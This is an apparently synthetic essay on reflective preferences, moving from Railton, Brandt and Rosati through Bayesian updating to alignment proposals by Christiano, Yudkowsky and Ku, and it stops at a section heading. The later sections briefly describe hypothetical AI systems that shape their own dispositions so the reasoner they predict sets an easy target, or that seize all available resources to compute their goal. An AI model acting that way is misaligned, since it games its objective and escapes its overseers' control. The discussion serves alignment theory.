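# Inferring what a person would want under idealised reflection

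## Actual wants, reflective wants and the basics of Bayesian inference

People often distinguish between what they want and what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better. Several philosophical theories define a person's good by these hypothetical wants. The distinction also comes up in ordinary life when someone gives advice, acts for a relative who cannot speak, or puts off a large decision because she does not yet trust her own inclination. Each case requires inferring, from evidence, wants that nobody currently has. The usual tools for reasoning under uncertainty apply to this inference, though it has some difficulties of its own.

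A person's *actual preferences* are what she wants now, as shown by her choices, statements or feelings. Her *reflective preferences* are what she would want after a specified process of idealised reflection. Peter Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, gives an example in which the two differ. Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. But he is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon make him better. Railton imagines a "Lonnie-Plus", who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. He is Lonnie's *idealised self*, the hypothetical version of the person who has completed the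 reflection, and the changes that turn Lonnie into Lonnie-Plus are the *idealisation procedure*.

Lonnie already wants to feel better and is wrong only about what will help. People can also be mistaken about the object of a wish. A man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he learned this. Other cases involve no false belief. A woman is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. She knows that giving the money to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives, and she would give it if she pictured those lives vividly. Another person believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ morally. He has to give up one of these convictions, and someone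 else with the same three might give up a different one. A woman may also want her colleague to fail and suffer, but wish she did not want this. Learning more about the colleague might not remove the desire, so correcting her requires favouring one of her attitudes over the other.

An adviser could use an encyclopaedia to correct the puppy owner's mistake, but not to work out which conviction the second man would abandon, because that depends on how firmly he holds each one. A claim about reflective preferences is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which corrections the idealisation procedure includes.

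### The idealised self in theories of a person's good

A *full-information account* defines a person's good as what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this approach partly to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Roughly, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being, whatever other properties the options have. Mill thereby made a person's good depend on her informed preferences rather than on some fixed thing, such as the sensation of pleasure.

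Richard Brandt developed the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). According to Loeb (1995), Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The procedure is supposed to be value-free because it confronts the person vividly with information, without appealing to what she ought to want. Brandt proposes to replace talk of "the best thing to do" with talk of the rational thing to do, meaning what a person with such desires would do if fully informed. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells an example of how this was meant to guide choice. A Harvard professor is weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new position after cognitive psychotherapy, and believes the answer will settle what to choose.

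In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treats a person as a human life lived according to a plan. The plan is rational if it fits the principles of rational choice, applied to the features of her situation, and if she would choose it with what he calls full deliberative rationality, which means knowing the relevant facts and having thought carefully about the consequences. Her good is what she would pursue under such a plan, so whether a single desire counts towards it depends on how that desire fits with the rest.

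Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about her own constitution, circumstances and history, and about the laws that govern them. The result is A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for herself. In Lonnie's case, for example, Lonnie-Plus has no wish to consult a doctor, because he already knows anything a doctor could tell him, but Lonnie may have good reason to see one. Someone who predicts only what the idealised self would choose for himself will therefore often predict the wrong thing.

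Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls accounts of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, puts the idea as a question a person can ask herself: what would my fully informed self have me pursue? The dehydration example makes this question look easier than it is, because a doctor can predict what Lonnie-Plus would advise. Rosati begins with choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, where each path would turn the chooser into a somewhat different person with different loves and aversions. It is much less clear who could predict the advice of someone fully acquainted with both paths, or whether there would be only one piece of advice to predict.

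*Idealising subjectivism* extends this idea from a person's own good to everything she might value, including the welfare of strangers. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. These attitudes may be desires, judgments, commitments or intentions.

The words "and because" in the definition require the idealised attitude to explain the value. Suppose that cruelty were bad as a plain fact about the universe, whatever anyone felt about it. A fully informed mind would know this fact and might come to oppose cruelty for that reason. The "if and only if" would then hold, but the view would be the opposite of subjectivism, because the badness would explain the attitude. An idealising subjectivist can accept that every idealised self on earth would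 oppose cruelty, as long as that opposition makes cruelty bad. But he must also accept that if some coherent and fully informed person would still want others to suffer, then suffering is valuable relative to that person, who makes no mistake about his own values in pursuing it.

Loeb attributes the resilience of full-information theories under heavy criticism to two intuitions that informed desires seem to satisfy together. The first is that what is good for a person must connect with what can move her, since a "good" that left her cold under all conditions would hardly be hers. The second is that motivation based on accurate information is better than motivation based on ignorance, such as that of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass without knowing it holds poison. The first intuition alone would lead to a theory of actual preferences, including her preference for the poisoned glass,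 while the second alone is compatible with a good that has nothing to do with the person's desires.

Railton also observes, in support, that someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it is really part of her good usually suspects that she knows too little or has not thought well about what she knows. Learning that she would still want herself to want it if she had full information and reasoned soundly would ease the worry, and learning the opposite would deepen it. Loeb explains the appeal of these theories but concludes that they are untenable, and the debate continues. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account either lacks normative force or is circular, while Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers the most influential objections to the wider family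 of theories.

### Making value and tracking it

One can consult an idealised self without being a subjectivist. *Ideal Decisions (2005)*, a blog post on Railton's proposal, adapts the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something in my interest because my idealised self would choose it, or would my idealised self choose it because it is in my interest? The post finds it plausible that the idealised choice picks out what is best for a person, which is compatible with either answer. On the *constitutive* use of the idealised self, its attitudes make things valuable. On the *evidential* use, they are a sign of what is valuable, and the value has some other source.

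David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), argued that this distinction is a problem for subjectivists. As Sobel sets out the argument, Enoch compares idealisation to improving a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time, independent of the watch, that the watch will then show more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and there would not be this reason to improve it. Similarly, Enoch thinks it makes natural sense to want to inform and correct a person's desires only if there is an independent truth for the corrected desires to track. Subjectivists can therefore justify appealing to actual desires, which yield hopeless verdicts, but have no rationale of their own for appealing to idealised desires, which yield better ones. Enoch allows an exception for subjectivists who offer their theory as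 a revision of ordinary thought about value, and Sobel points out that many prominent subjectivists have done so.

Sobel replies that idealisation has a purpose Enoch overlooks, which is to give the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first spoonful. They need not believe that any flavour is best independently of what she likes, and they can run the test blind, without favouring any answer. The reply seems right but incomplete. It explains why one would inform the puppy's owner, or have the buyer of the piano imagine the lives at stake. It gives less reason to idealise the wants of the man with three incompatible convictions or the woman with the unwanted desire, who may both understand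 their options perfectly well. A procedure that settles such conflicts needs some further justification.

Railton's account is mixed. He says that the truth-maker for a claim about Lonnie's interests is the whole set of underlying facts about Lonnie: his constitution, his tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones, and the effects of the drinks he could have. The wants of Lonnie-Plus follow from these facts and do not create the interest. That looks evidential, but the facts are about Lonnie, and no value exists apart from him. James Griffin's position is mixed in another way. Sobel lists him among the philosophers who elaborated or endorsed informed-desire accounts, but Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, cites Griffin's claim that desires are subordinate to what is good.

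On both uses, someone who has to act must work out what the idealised attitudes are. If they constitute value, uncertainty about them is uncertainty about what is valuable. If they are evidence of value, she must also judge how reliable that evidence is, though she may have other ways of finding out what is valuable that don't involve a hypothetical person.

Sobel mentions the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised agent would want, and Fumagalli answers a similar objection, that such preferences cannot feasibly be reconstructed. This difficulty is a serious concern for anyone using the theories, but it is weak evidence that they are false, since a definition can be correct and hard to apply. Nor does it show that people know nothing about what they would want. Railton describes one way ordinary people learn about their interests without knowing the theory.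 Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he comes across 7-Up, drinks several bottles, and wakes up better. After a few more trips he has come to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, though he may never have heard of dehydration. Such trial and error can fail, and a person may live a normal life without ever discovering some of her most basic interests. But if the mechanism exists, it supports a few qualified predictions. People should ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, their judgment should improve with experience, and people in similar personal and social situations should tend to have similar values. Railton claims only that these predictions accord with widely held views, not that he has confirmed them.

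### Credences, Bayes' theorem and expected utility

An inquirer can use predictions of that kind to decide which evidence to take seriously, but not how far to change her mind when she gets it. Bayesian inference is the standard account of how far she should change it. It begins with *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainty that a hypothesis is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Her credence before she gets a piece of evidence is her *prior*, and her credence afterwards is her *posterior*. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

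Suppose a cyclist rode over some broken glass last night. Such rides seldom end in a puncture, and her prior that the tyre has one is 0.1. In the morning the tyre feels soft. She thinks the chance of a soft tyre is 0.9 if there is a puncture, and 0.15 if there is not, because old inner tubes lose some air overnight anyway. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

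With her numbers, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The denominator is this plus the chance of a soft tyre and no puncture, 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, which makes 0.225. The posterior is therefore 0.09 / 0.225, or 0.4. Counting mornings gives the same result. Out of 1,000 mornings like this one, 100 would follow a puncture, and the tyre would be soft on 90 of them. It would also be soft on 135 of the other 900. So 90 of the 225 soft tyres, or 40%, would have a puncture.

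The result is well below 0.9, and people who confuse the two figures mix up the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 0.9 to 0.15, or six to one. If a soft tyre were equally probable with and without a puncture, finding one should not have changed her estimate of the probability of a puncture.

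The theorem only relates credences to one another. *Conditionalisation* is the further rule that when a person learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. She can then repeat the step as she learns more. Suppose the cyclist pumps up the tyre and finds it soft again half an hour later. Given all she has seen so far, she puts the chance of this at 0.9 with a puncture and 0.1 without. Her credence of 0.4 is now the prior, and her new posterior is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), about 0.86.

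To decide what to do, she needs a *utility function* as well as credences. This assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly she prefers them. Suppose a smooth ride to work has utility 10, breaking down on the way 0, and taking the bus 7, and that a punctured tyre is sure to fail. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Before she touched the tyre, cycling had an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, more than the bus's 7. With her credence in a puncture at 0.4, it falls to 6, so she should take the bus. The bus becomes the better option once that credence exceeds 0.3, so she can have good reason to leave the bicycle at home while still thinking the tyre is probably sound.

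Brandt's professor could set up his problem in the same way. His hypotheses are that his idealised self would favour Los Angeles and that it would favour Harvard. His evidence might include how he felt during a week's visit and how similar moves turned out for colleagues with similar tastes. But he cannot check the answer by completing a course of cognitive psychotherapy, as the cyclist can by holding the inner tube under water. The cyclist also knew how much she minded breaking down, while the professor is unsure how much prestige or sunshine would matter to him on reflection, so he is uncertain about the utilities too.

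## Specifying the counterfactual

Brandt's professor can give a credence to "my idealised self would favour Los Angeles" only if he knows what would make it true. People seldom settle this when they reflect. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On the limits of idealized values* that they ask what they would think if they understood a situation better, or if some emotion or bias were not blinding them. These questions can have different answers. A man who learned everything about a job offer while still furious with his employer might want to move. If he instead calmed down but learned nothing new, he might want to stay.

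A question about what someone would want on reflection is incomplete until we specify which version of the person starts the reflection, how they are idealised, what question the idealised self answers, and which facts are held fixed. Suppose a man with advanced dementia catches pneumonia, and his daughter has to tell the doctors whether to give him antibiotics. She wonders what he would want on reflection. At sixty, while working as a historian, he told her he would hate to go on living once he could no longer read. He has forgotten saying so, and he seems to enjoy most afternoons in the garden.

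She will probably predict a refusal if she starts from the man of sixty. Starting from the man in the garden means imagining more knowledge and reasoning power in someone who has lost most of both, and the obvious way to do that is to imagine the historian again. She also has to choose which of his attitudes to correct. At sixty, his picture of dementia came from one visit to a bad nursing home, and she might correct only that. She might also remove his scorn for a life without books, if she counts it as a bias rather than one of his values.

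Even then, the daughter has to decide whose treatment she is asking about. She needs to know what the lucid, well-informed man would want for the man in the bed, who has dementia. What he would want for his lucid self doesn't help her, because almost anyone in that position would want antibiotics for pneumonia. Finally, she has to decide what to hold constant. The historian was religious, and he might lose his faith if he spent years studying philosophy. Letting him revise his faith, rather than treating it as fixed, may reverse the answer about the antibiotics.

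The phrase "on reflection" does not specify any of this. Two relatives could agree about every fact of his life and still give different answers, because they are predicting different things. Whether the versions of the question tend to have the same answer is a separate, partly empirical matter.

### What the idealised self wants, and for whom

Suppose a woman's mother had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, and a blood test could show whether the woman will develop it too. She is deciding whether to have children, and knowing the result would help her. Her fully informed self already knows whether she carries the gene, so it has no use for the test, just as Lonnie-Plus had no use for a doctor. On a full-information account based only on what this self wants for itself, the test would do her no good. The same reasoning would count against reading, asking questions or experimenting.

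Robert Shope named this mistake the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. A philosopher commits it by analysing a fact about the actual situation in terms of what would happen if some condition held, when that condition would change the fact. Here the condition is full information. The woman needs the test because she is ignorant, so imagining her fully informed removes the need.

Conditions other than information can cause the same problem. In a case Michael Smith borrows from Gary Watson, a squash player has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racquet. If he were perfectly composed, he would walk over and shake hands. The actual player should go straight to the changing room, because he may hit his opponent if he gets close enough.

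Railton avoids this result by asking what the idealised self would want its actual counterpart to want. The composed player wants the angry one to leave.

Suppose the woman does not carry the gene. Her informed self knows this, and might simply want her to want children and to skip the test, which costs money and would cause her a month of worry. But she cannot act on a fact she does not have. The test comes out as worth having only if we hold her evidence constant and ask what her informed self would want her to do in any situation that looks to her like this one. A friend who knows the result can use the version of the question that includes it, but the woman herself can use only the version that holds her evidence constant.

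The desires an idealised self would want a person to have can also differ from the outcomes it would want for him. For example, an insomniac's informed self wants him to sleep, but it knows that trying to fall asleep keeps him awake, so it also wants him to stop wanting to sleep while he lies awake.

### Reflection environments and reflection strategies

So far the idealisation procedure has been a list of corrections. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor treats it as a course of events that a person could in principle live through. He divides it into two components, the *reflection environment* (the options she has) and the *reflection strategy* (how she would use them).

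Gloor's example environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake in a forest. A superintelligent AI adviser knows the various schools of philosophy and answers questions as neutrally as it can. Gloor doubts that it can be entirely neutral about values, since nobody can do philosophy without some method. The person can also run experiments in virtual reality on copies of herself to find out what she would have come to value if she had read the same authors in a different order, or if she had grown up in a poorer family or with another gender. She can talk to simulated historical figures, study how other people's reflection ended, and give a copy a sharper mind or emotions she has never felt. The copies write up what they learned. If a copy has an insight too hard to put into words, she may let that copy decide. At the end, whoever has the authority to decide gives the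 adviser a precise specification of values, and these count as the person's idealised values.

The strategy covers everything this description leaves open, such as which questions the person asks, which experiments she runs, when she stops and how firmly she guards the convictions she arrived with. One person might consult the adviser twice and go home, while another might hand everything over to one of her copies. Someone predicting the outcome for a friend can stipulate the mansion and the adviser, but has less freedom to stipulate the strategy if the outcome is to be the friend's and not the predictor's own.

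An environment can also change things that the inquirer meant to hold constant. Gloor points out that years alone in the mansion could make a person lonely and bored, while company would make her sympathise with her companions' values and want to impress them. The outside world is on pause, so nobody is starving while she thinks. If her commitment to famine relief depends partly on a sense of urgency, it may fade, and reflection may come to feel less like a mission and more like a personal project. That change could correct a distortion or introduce one. Gloor takes the same view of removing competition for status, which the mansion might do. Without it she might think more honestly, but she might also adopt values that could never motivate her in everyday life.

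Other dangers are more obvious. She could ask for an experiment on types of pleasure and lose centuries to it. Outsiders could simulate her environment to try to influence the result, which Gloor calls a "value attack". Gloor also imagines a candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. To the person eating it, this might feel like being convinced by an argument, while an observer would think something had gone wrong. Gloor thinks such failures are avoidable in theory but perhaps not in practice. To exclude the candy, the designer needs a view about which changes of mind count as learning, and that view is partly evaluative. It is therefore hard to see how a procedure this rich could be the value-free one Brandt hoped for.

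### Christiano's formalisation of indirect normativity

The attempt to state such a procedure mathematically came out of AI research. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm consider a future AI system whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. Nobody knows how to write down a function that captures what people care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *indirect normativity* refers to specifying the values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

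Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, states the aim compactly in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He thinks a utility function could probably describe his preferences, but that it is unlikely to be simple, and he certainly doesn't know it. He therefore defines the utility of a possible world *w*, meaning a complete way things could go, as:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

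This definition still contains the words "I" and "idealised". In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) had set out to replace such words with objects precise enough for a computer program.

A mathematical model of a person's brain takes the place of "I". Nobody can write such a model by hand, so the formalisation picks her out by fitting a model to data about her. The data might include measurements of her brain, what she saw and heard, and what she then said and did. A candidate model is a program that takes in what reaches her senses and returns her response. Any finite record leaves many candidates standing. They agree about everything she has done so far, and disagree about what she would do in surroundings she has never met, which is the only thing the rest of the construction uses. A prior therefore has to choose between them. A common choice in formal work favours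 short programs. If m is a model, D the data and L(m) the length of m in bits, then

P(m | D) is proportional to P(D | m) × 2^(−L(m))

This is Bayes' theorem without the denominator, which is the same for every model. If two programs make the data equally probable and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one receives 2^10, or 1,024, times as much credence. The longer one would have to make the data 1,024 times as probable to receive equal credence. A program that stores her past responses and plays them back fits the record perfectly, but it has to grow with the record, so given enough data, a program that captures how she thinks should receive more credence. Why shorter programs should be favoured is a general question about priors.

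A prior of this kind can also select the wrong model. A few months earlier, Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had pointed out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour might be essentially that description. Fitting the model would then reveal nothing about her alone, yet the next step requires a model of her that can be moved into other surroundings. Christiano also considered that a far more powerful agent might be simulating her. That agent could alter her environment without her noticing and so control what the measurements show. He thought changes to the simplicity measure might remove one hazard or another, but saw no ready solution to all of them.

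The next step is to specify, again as a program, the environment in which the model reflects. The person has a very powerful computer and an enormous amount of time, perhaps centuries. She can use the computer to run further copies of herself, or communities of them, and so build something like Gloor's mansion. The specification can therefore be fairly bare, because Christiano left the question of how people ought to reflect to her, and she has far more time to think about it than he had.

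When she has finished, the model returns its output, which defines the utility function U. Each component is now a mathematical object, so U is one too, whether or not anyone runs the program. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and hard to calculate exactly. An AI system could pursue this goal without running the program, by reasoning about what the program would probably return and acting on its best estimate.

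Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. It handles the conditional fallacy well because the reasoner rates worlds, rather than reporting what she wants for herself in the simulated room. These include worlds in which an ignorant woman takes a blood test and others in which the same woman does not.

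Because U rates worlds, a system choosing an action *a* would need the expected value of U if it did *a*. Calculating this requires a probability distribution over worlds and an account of what "if it did *a*" means, which philosophers disagree about. In the Arbital essay, Christiano therefore considers a variant, U′(a), which is how good he would judge the *action* to be after idealised reflection. The reasoner then has to settle the disputed questions about decision theory as well as those about value. She also has to foresee the consequences of each action, but Christiano argues that she needs to be only as wise as the AI system using her verdicts. If the system cannot predict that she would like some excellent effect of an action, her approval could not have guided its choice anyway.

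### Yudkowsky and Ku

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is mainly about combining the wishes of all humanity, but it starts from a single person. Her *extrapolated volition* is roughly what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished she were. The first two conditions cover ordinary mistakes. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated volition is for box B. The third condition covers conflicts that more information can't settle. The woman who wants her colleague to fail wishes she did not, and the condition counts against that desire because the person she wishes to be lacks it. Christiano's formalisation has no such condition, so his reasoner could keep her spite or get rid of it, and either result would count as the answer.

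June Ku's proposal likewise builds the person's wishes about her own wishes into the definition. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The AI system uses this model to select a decision algorithm for each brain, which describes the brain in terms of credences and preferences. The algorithm has to match the structure of the brain's causal processes and compress its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Ku explains in a later comment that this step uses the brain's responses to all possible inputs, not just those it has received. Assuming unlimited computation and a complete model lets Ku avoid Christiano's difficulty of guessing from a finite record how someone would respond to strange surroundings.

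In *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, Ku then defines a brain's *rational utility function* as the utility function its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. These decisions are about what to value and how to decide. They are optimal if they best satisfy the brain's own higher-order preferences, which are preferences about those same matters. So if the spiteful woman's higher-order preferences are firmly against spite, her rational utility function gives no weight to her colleague's failure.

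One participant in that exchange wondered how anyone could measure distortion or tell which distortions are unrelated, which is the candy problem again. In another discussion, *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a commenter prefers Christiano's design to Ku's because it commits to less about metaethics. The commenter also doubts that people's fundamental norms determine much of what they believe about morality, since their surroundings and the status games they play have so much influence. If that is right, Ku's definition may leave much undetermined even with a perfect model of the brain. Christiano's would still give an answer, but that answer might depend heavily on the simulated room.

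### The hypothetical reasoner and the system that predicts her

An AI system that pursues U has to predict what the reasoner would conclude. Early readers of the 2012 proposal worried that the system could also influence her conclusion. Her computer may be powerful enough to work out how the system would behave. If she does this before answering, her answer depends partly on what the system is disposed to do, and the system could score higher by having whatever dispositions lead her to set an easy target. This could happen without any communication between them. Similarly, if a landlord could foresee perfectly how every applicant would behave, a man who would certainly burn the building down if refused might get a lease without threatening anyone.

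One defence is for the reasoner to ignore the system and decide on her answer without working out what it would do. This seems sound as long as she keeps to it. But it stops her from testing a draft of her answer by seeing how a powerful system would act on it. She might badly want that check, and nothing in the definition prevents her from trying it once she thinks she understands the danger. The specification is therefore only as safe as her judgment about whether to try it. The problem arises only when a predictor is trying to obtain a high score from the person it predicts. The historian's daughter may let convenience bias her prediction of what her father would want, but she cannot influence what he would have concluded.

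A more general complaint is that the reasoner hardly resembles anyone. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every simplification in the brain model is also an ethical decision. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity for hunger seems to be part of why people sympathise with those who suffer. The author also thinks best on walks or lying face down on a couch, so perhaps the model needs a body. Someone must also choose how long to run the model, and although people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, nobody has useful intuitions about whether three hundred simulated years are better than three thousand. The post concludes that the proposal only hides its value judgments in decisions about implementation.

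"Hides" seems too strong, since a precise specification lets critics find these choices, as this one did. But someone still has to make the choices, and a small change in them could matter a great deal over centuries. The blog post acknowledges that the reasoner's views might settle down in the long run whatever the starting conditions, but rightly doesn't assume that they will. It also objects to letting one brain decide for everyone. This is a serious problem for a plan to govern the world, but not for the formalisation as an account of what that one person would want.

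Christiano later proposed HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which does not require anyone to think for centuries. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that imitates how she would answer if she had such a machine herself. She can thus consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Each copy can work for a short time and remain close to her ordinary self. Gloor notes that HCH aims to formalise idealised judgment, which one could consult on any question, and that it does not return a utility function. HCH introduces a new uncertainty, since nobody knows whether many short efforts, however well organised, would reach the same conclusions as one person thinking for a very long time.

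No one could compute U, but this does less damage than one might expect, because people can reason about a result they cannot compute. For example, no one can count the primes below N = 2^(2^100), but the prime number theorem gives the total as about N divided by its natural logarithm, so roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of these numbers is prime. That is enough to set fair odds on whether a number drawn at random from that range is prime. Christiano hoped that U could be approached in a similar way. People can reason about what the reasoner would conclude, so an AI system at least as clever should be able to do so too, perhaps by watching people or asking them.

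Estimates of U are less secure than the estimate for the primes, which comes with a proof. Predictions about centuries of reflection rest on experience of people who have reflected for a few decades at most, none of them with a computer that could run copies of themselves. Rough estimates may be good enough for someone making up her own mind. They are riskier in a system that searches a vast number of options for the one with the highest estimated value, because the winner will often be an option whose value the system has overestimated. Such a system might also decide that its estimates were too rough, and seize all the resources it could to run the program after all.

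### Christiano's later version

Christiano returned to the problem in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to make an AI system honestly state what it knows instead of predicting what a human would say. He has said he changed his 2012 definition mainly because a system capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about something so abstract. A lesser concern was that the definition relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

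The new version builds the utility function from predictions that a capable system should be able to make anyway. Some are easy predictions about people, and others are predictions about the future that any system seeking power would need to make. The people who do the reflecting live in the real world, where their AI protects them while they think. A person today can delegate to a later version of herself in such a future, and that version can delegate in turn. The judgments at the end of this chain guide the system. People may choose to have a digital simulation do part of their thinking, but the definition does not impose this. Christiano would ideally like these people to be indistinguishable from the people who will actually exist, so that none of them concludes from her surroundings that she exists only in somebody's calculation.

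The starting person is much the same as before, but protected ordinary life replaces the room and the computer, and much more of the world stays as it is. A participant in the discussion *Humans reflecting on HRH* says the chain need not run only forwards. The appendix also describes a process in which people can delegate to the past, so that the whole chain is self-consistent. A warning in the same discussion also applies to the 2012 version. Requiring a utility function as output assumes that this is the best form for the answer, but people might discover on reflection that something else would serve them better.

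The revision has its own problems. A long chain of delegation may end with a person in a future that the system considers very improbable. The system can gain power without predicting such futures well, so it may be bad at the predictions the definition depends on. Also, because a real person has a life to attend to, the plan is to ask her only what she wants for her own future, and to have the system change course if it cannot give her that. This works only if she answers candidly. If she grows wiser, realises that something early in her own history was wrong and reports it, the system may bring about a different history in which she never exists. She therefore has a motive to keep quiet, and Christiano says it is not clear how to handle that. The reasoner in the 2012 version had no such motive, since she lived in none of the worlds she was rating.

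## Whether the question has a single answer

Christiano's definition of U gives one answer for each exact model of a brain and a room, because the same program run on the same input returns the same output. But a person who wonders what she would want on reflection has no such model in mind. She can leave the details vague if every reasonable way of filling them in leads to the same wants. If different ways lead to different wants, or if nobody could fill in some of the details, there may be no correct prediction. Similarly, there is perhaps no fact about who would have won the marathon at the 1940 Olympics, which were cancelled because of war.

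### Comparing lives from the inside

A full-information account needs an idealised self who knows what each possible life would be like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, and Rosati came to a similar conclusion the following year. The core of their argument is roughly this:

1. What is good for a person depends on which life she would prefer if she fully appreciated all the lives open to her.
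2. To appreciate some lives fully, she would need the tastes, feelings and ignorance of someone living them.
3. The tastes, feelings and ignorance that go with one life often exclude those that go with another.
4. To prefer one life to another in a fully informed way, she would have to appreciate both from a single point of view.

If all four premises are true, then for some choices there is no fully informed preference to predict, because nobody could form one.

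Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Choosing an ice cream flavour is different because, as Norlin explains Rosati's point, eating liquorice does not leave anyone with different tastes than eating peach would. The obtuse life may be quite pleasant for a person who never notices that she has hurt a friend. An adviser who did notice could not enjoy that life in the same way, and one who noticed nothing would miss most of what is good in the sympathetic life. Rosati thinks an adviser able to appreciate both would need such a changeable character that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

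Sobel's version concerns how the idealised self could acquire her knowledge. If she only read reports of the lives, she would not learn what they feel like. If she lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Once a person has experienced a few of the first kisses she could have had, she can no longer find out what another would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next, she would experience each one fresh, but she would also form a separate judgment in each. She might rank the convent first as a nun and the bank first as a banker, and she would not learn from living both lives how to combine the two rankings.

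The second premise is probably the weakest, at least if "fully" means "perfectly". People often compare experiences they cannot have at the same time. A man who was shy at twenty and is not at forty may remember shyness well enough to know he would not go back. His comparison is imperfect, but so is a comparison of two ice creams, since the first is already a memory when he tastes the second. Norlin also notes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to serious difficulties, not that such an adviser is impossible.

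A mind much larger than a human one might do better. It could have copies live the lives in parallel, keep all their memories without confusing them, and compare the lives from outside. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Loeb objects to appeals to such a mind because it would break the laws of human psychology. Those laws seem to describe how human brains happen to work, and physics does not obviously rule out a brain that works differently. But Sobel raises a harder problem in his 1994 article, where he argues that the limits full information removes play a fundamental part in making people value things as they do. A mind that can hold thousands of lives in view may not care about a first kiss the way the person it advises would.

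Rosati has a related objection that applies even if the adviser is possible. To grasp what a tactless woman does to her friends, her adviser must empathise with them. If the woman lacks that empathy, the adviser's wishes for her may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, and who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivations. A tactless woman who would like to be kinder then has a reason to listen, although one with no such ideal still does not. Loeb thinks no single theory can satisfy both the intuition that a person's good must be able to move her and the intuition that better-informed motivation is better.

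Many of these difficulties disappear if the idealised self needs less than full information. Norlin suggests that this self might know everything the actual person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept this, since she speaks of ordinary optimal conditions, in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Loeb objects to limiting the information to the science of the person's own day. On that account, milk would have been good for Lonnie if he had fallen ill before anyone understood dehydration.

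Norlin's more generous limit makes an idealised self possible but does not guarantee that there is only one. A woman may be capable of learning what it is like to spend forty years in a convent, or what it is like to spend them running a company, but not both. At least two idealised selves would then be as well informed as she could be.

### The order of learning, the company and the stopping point

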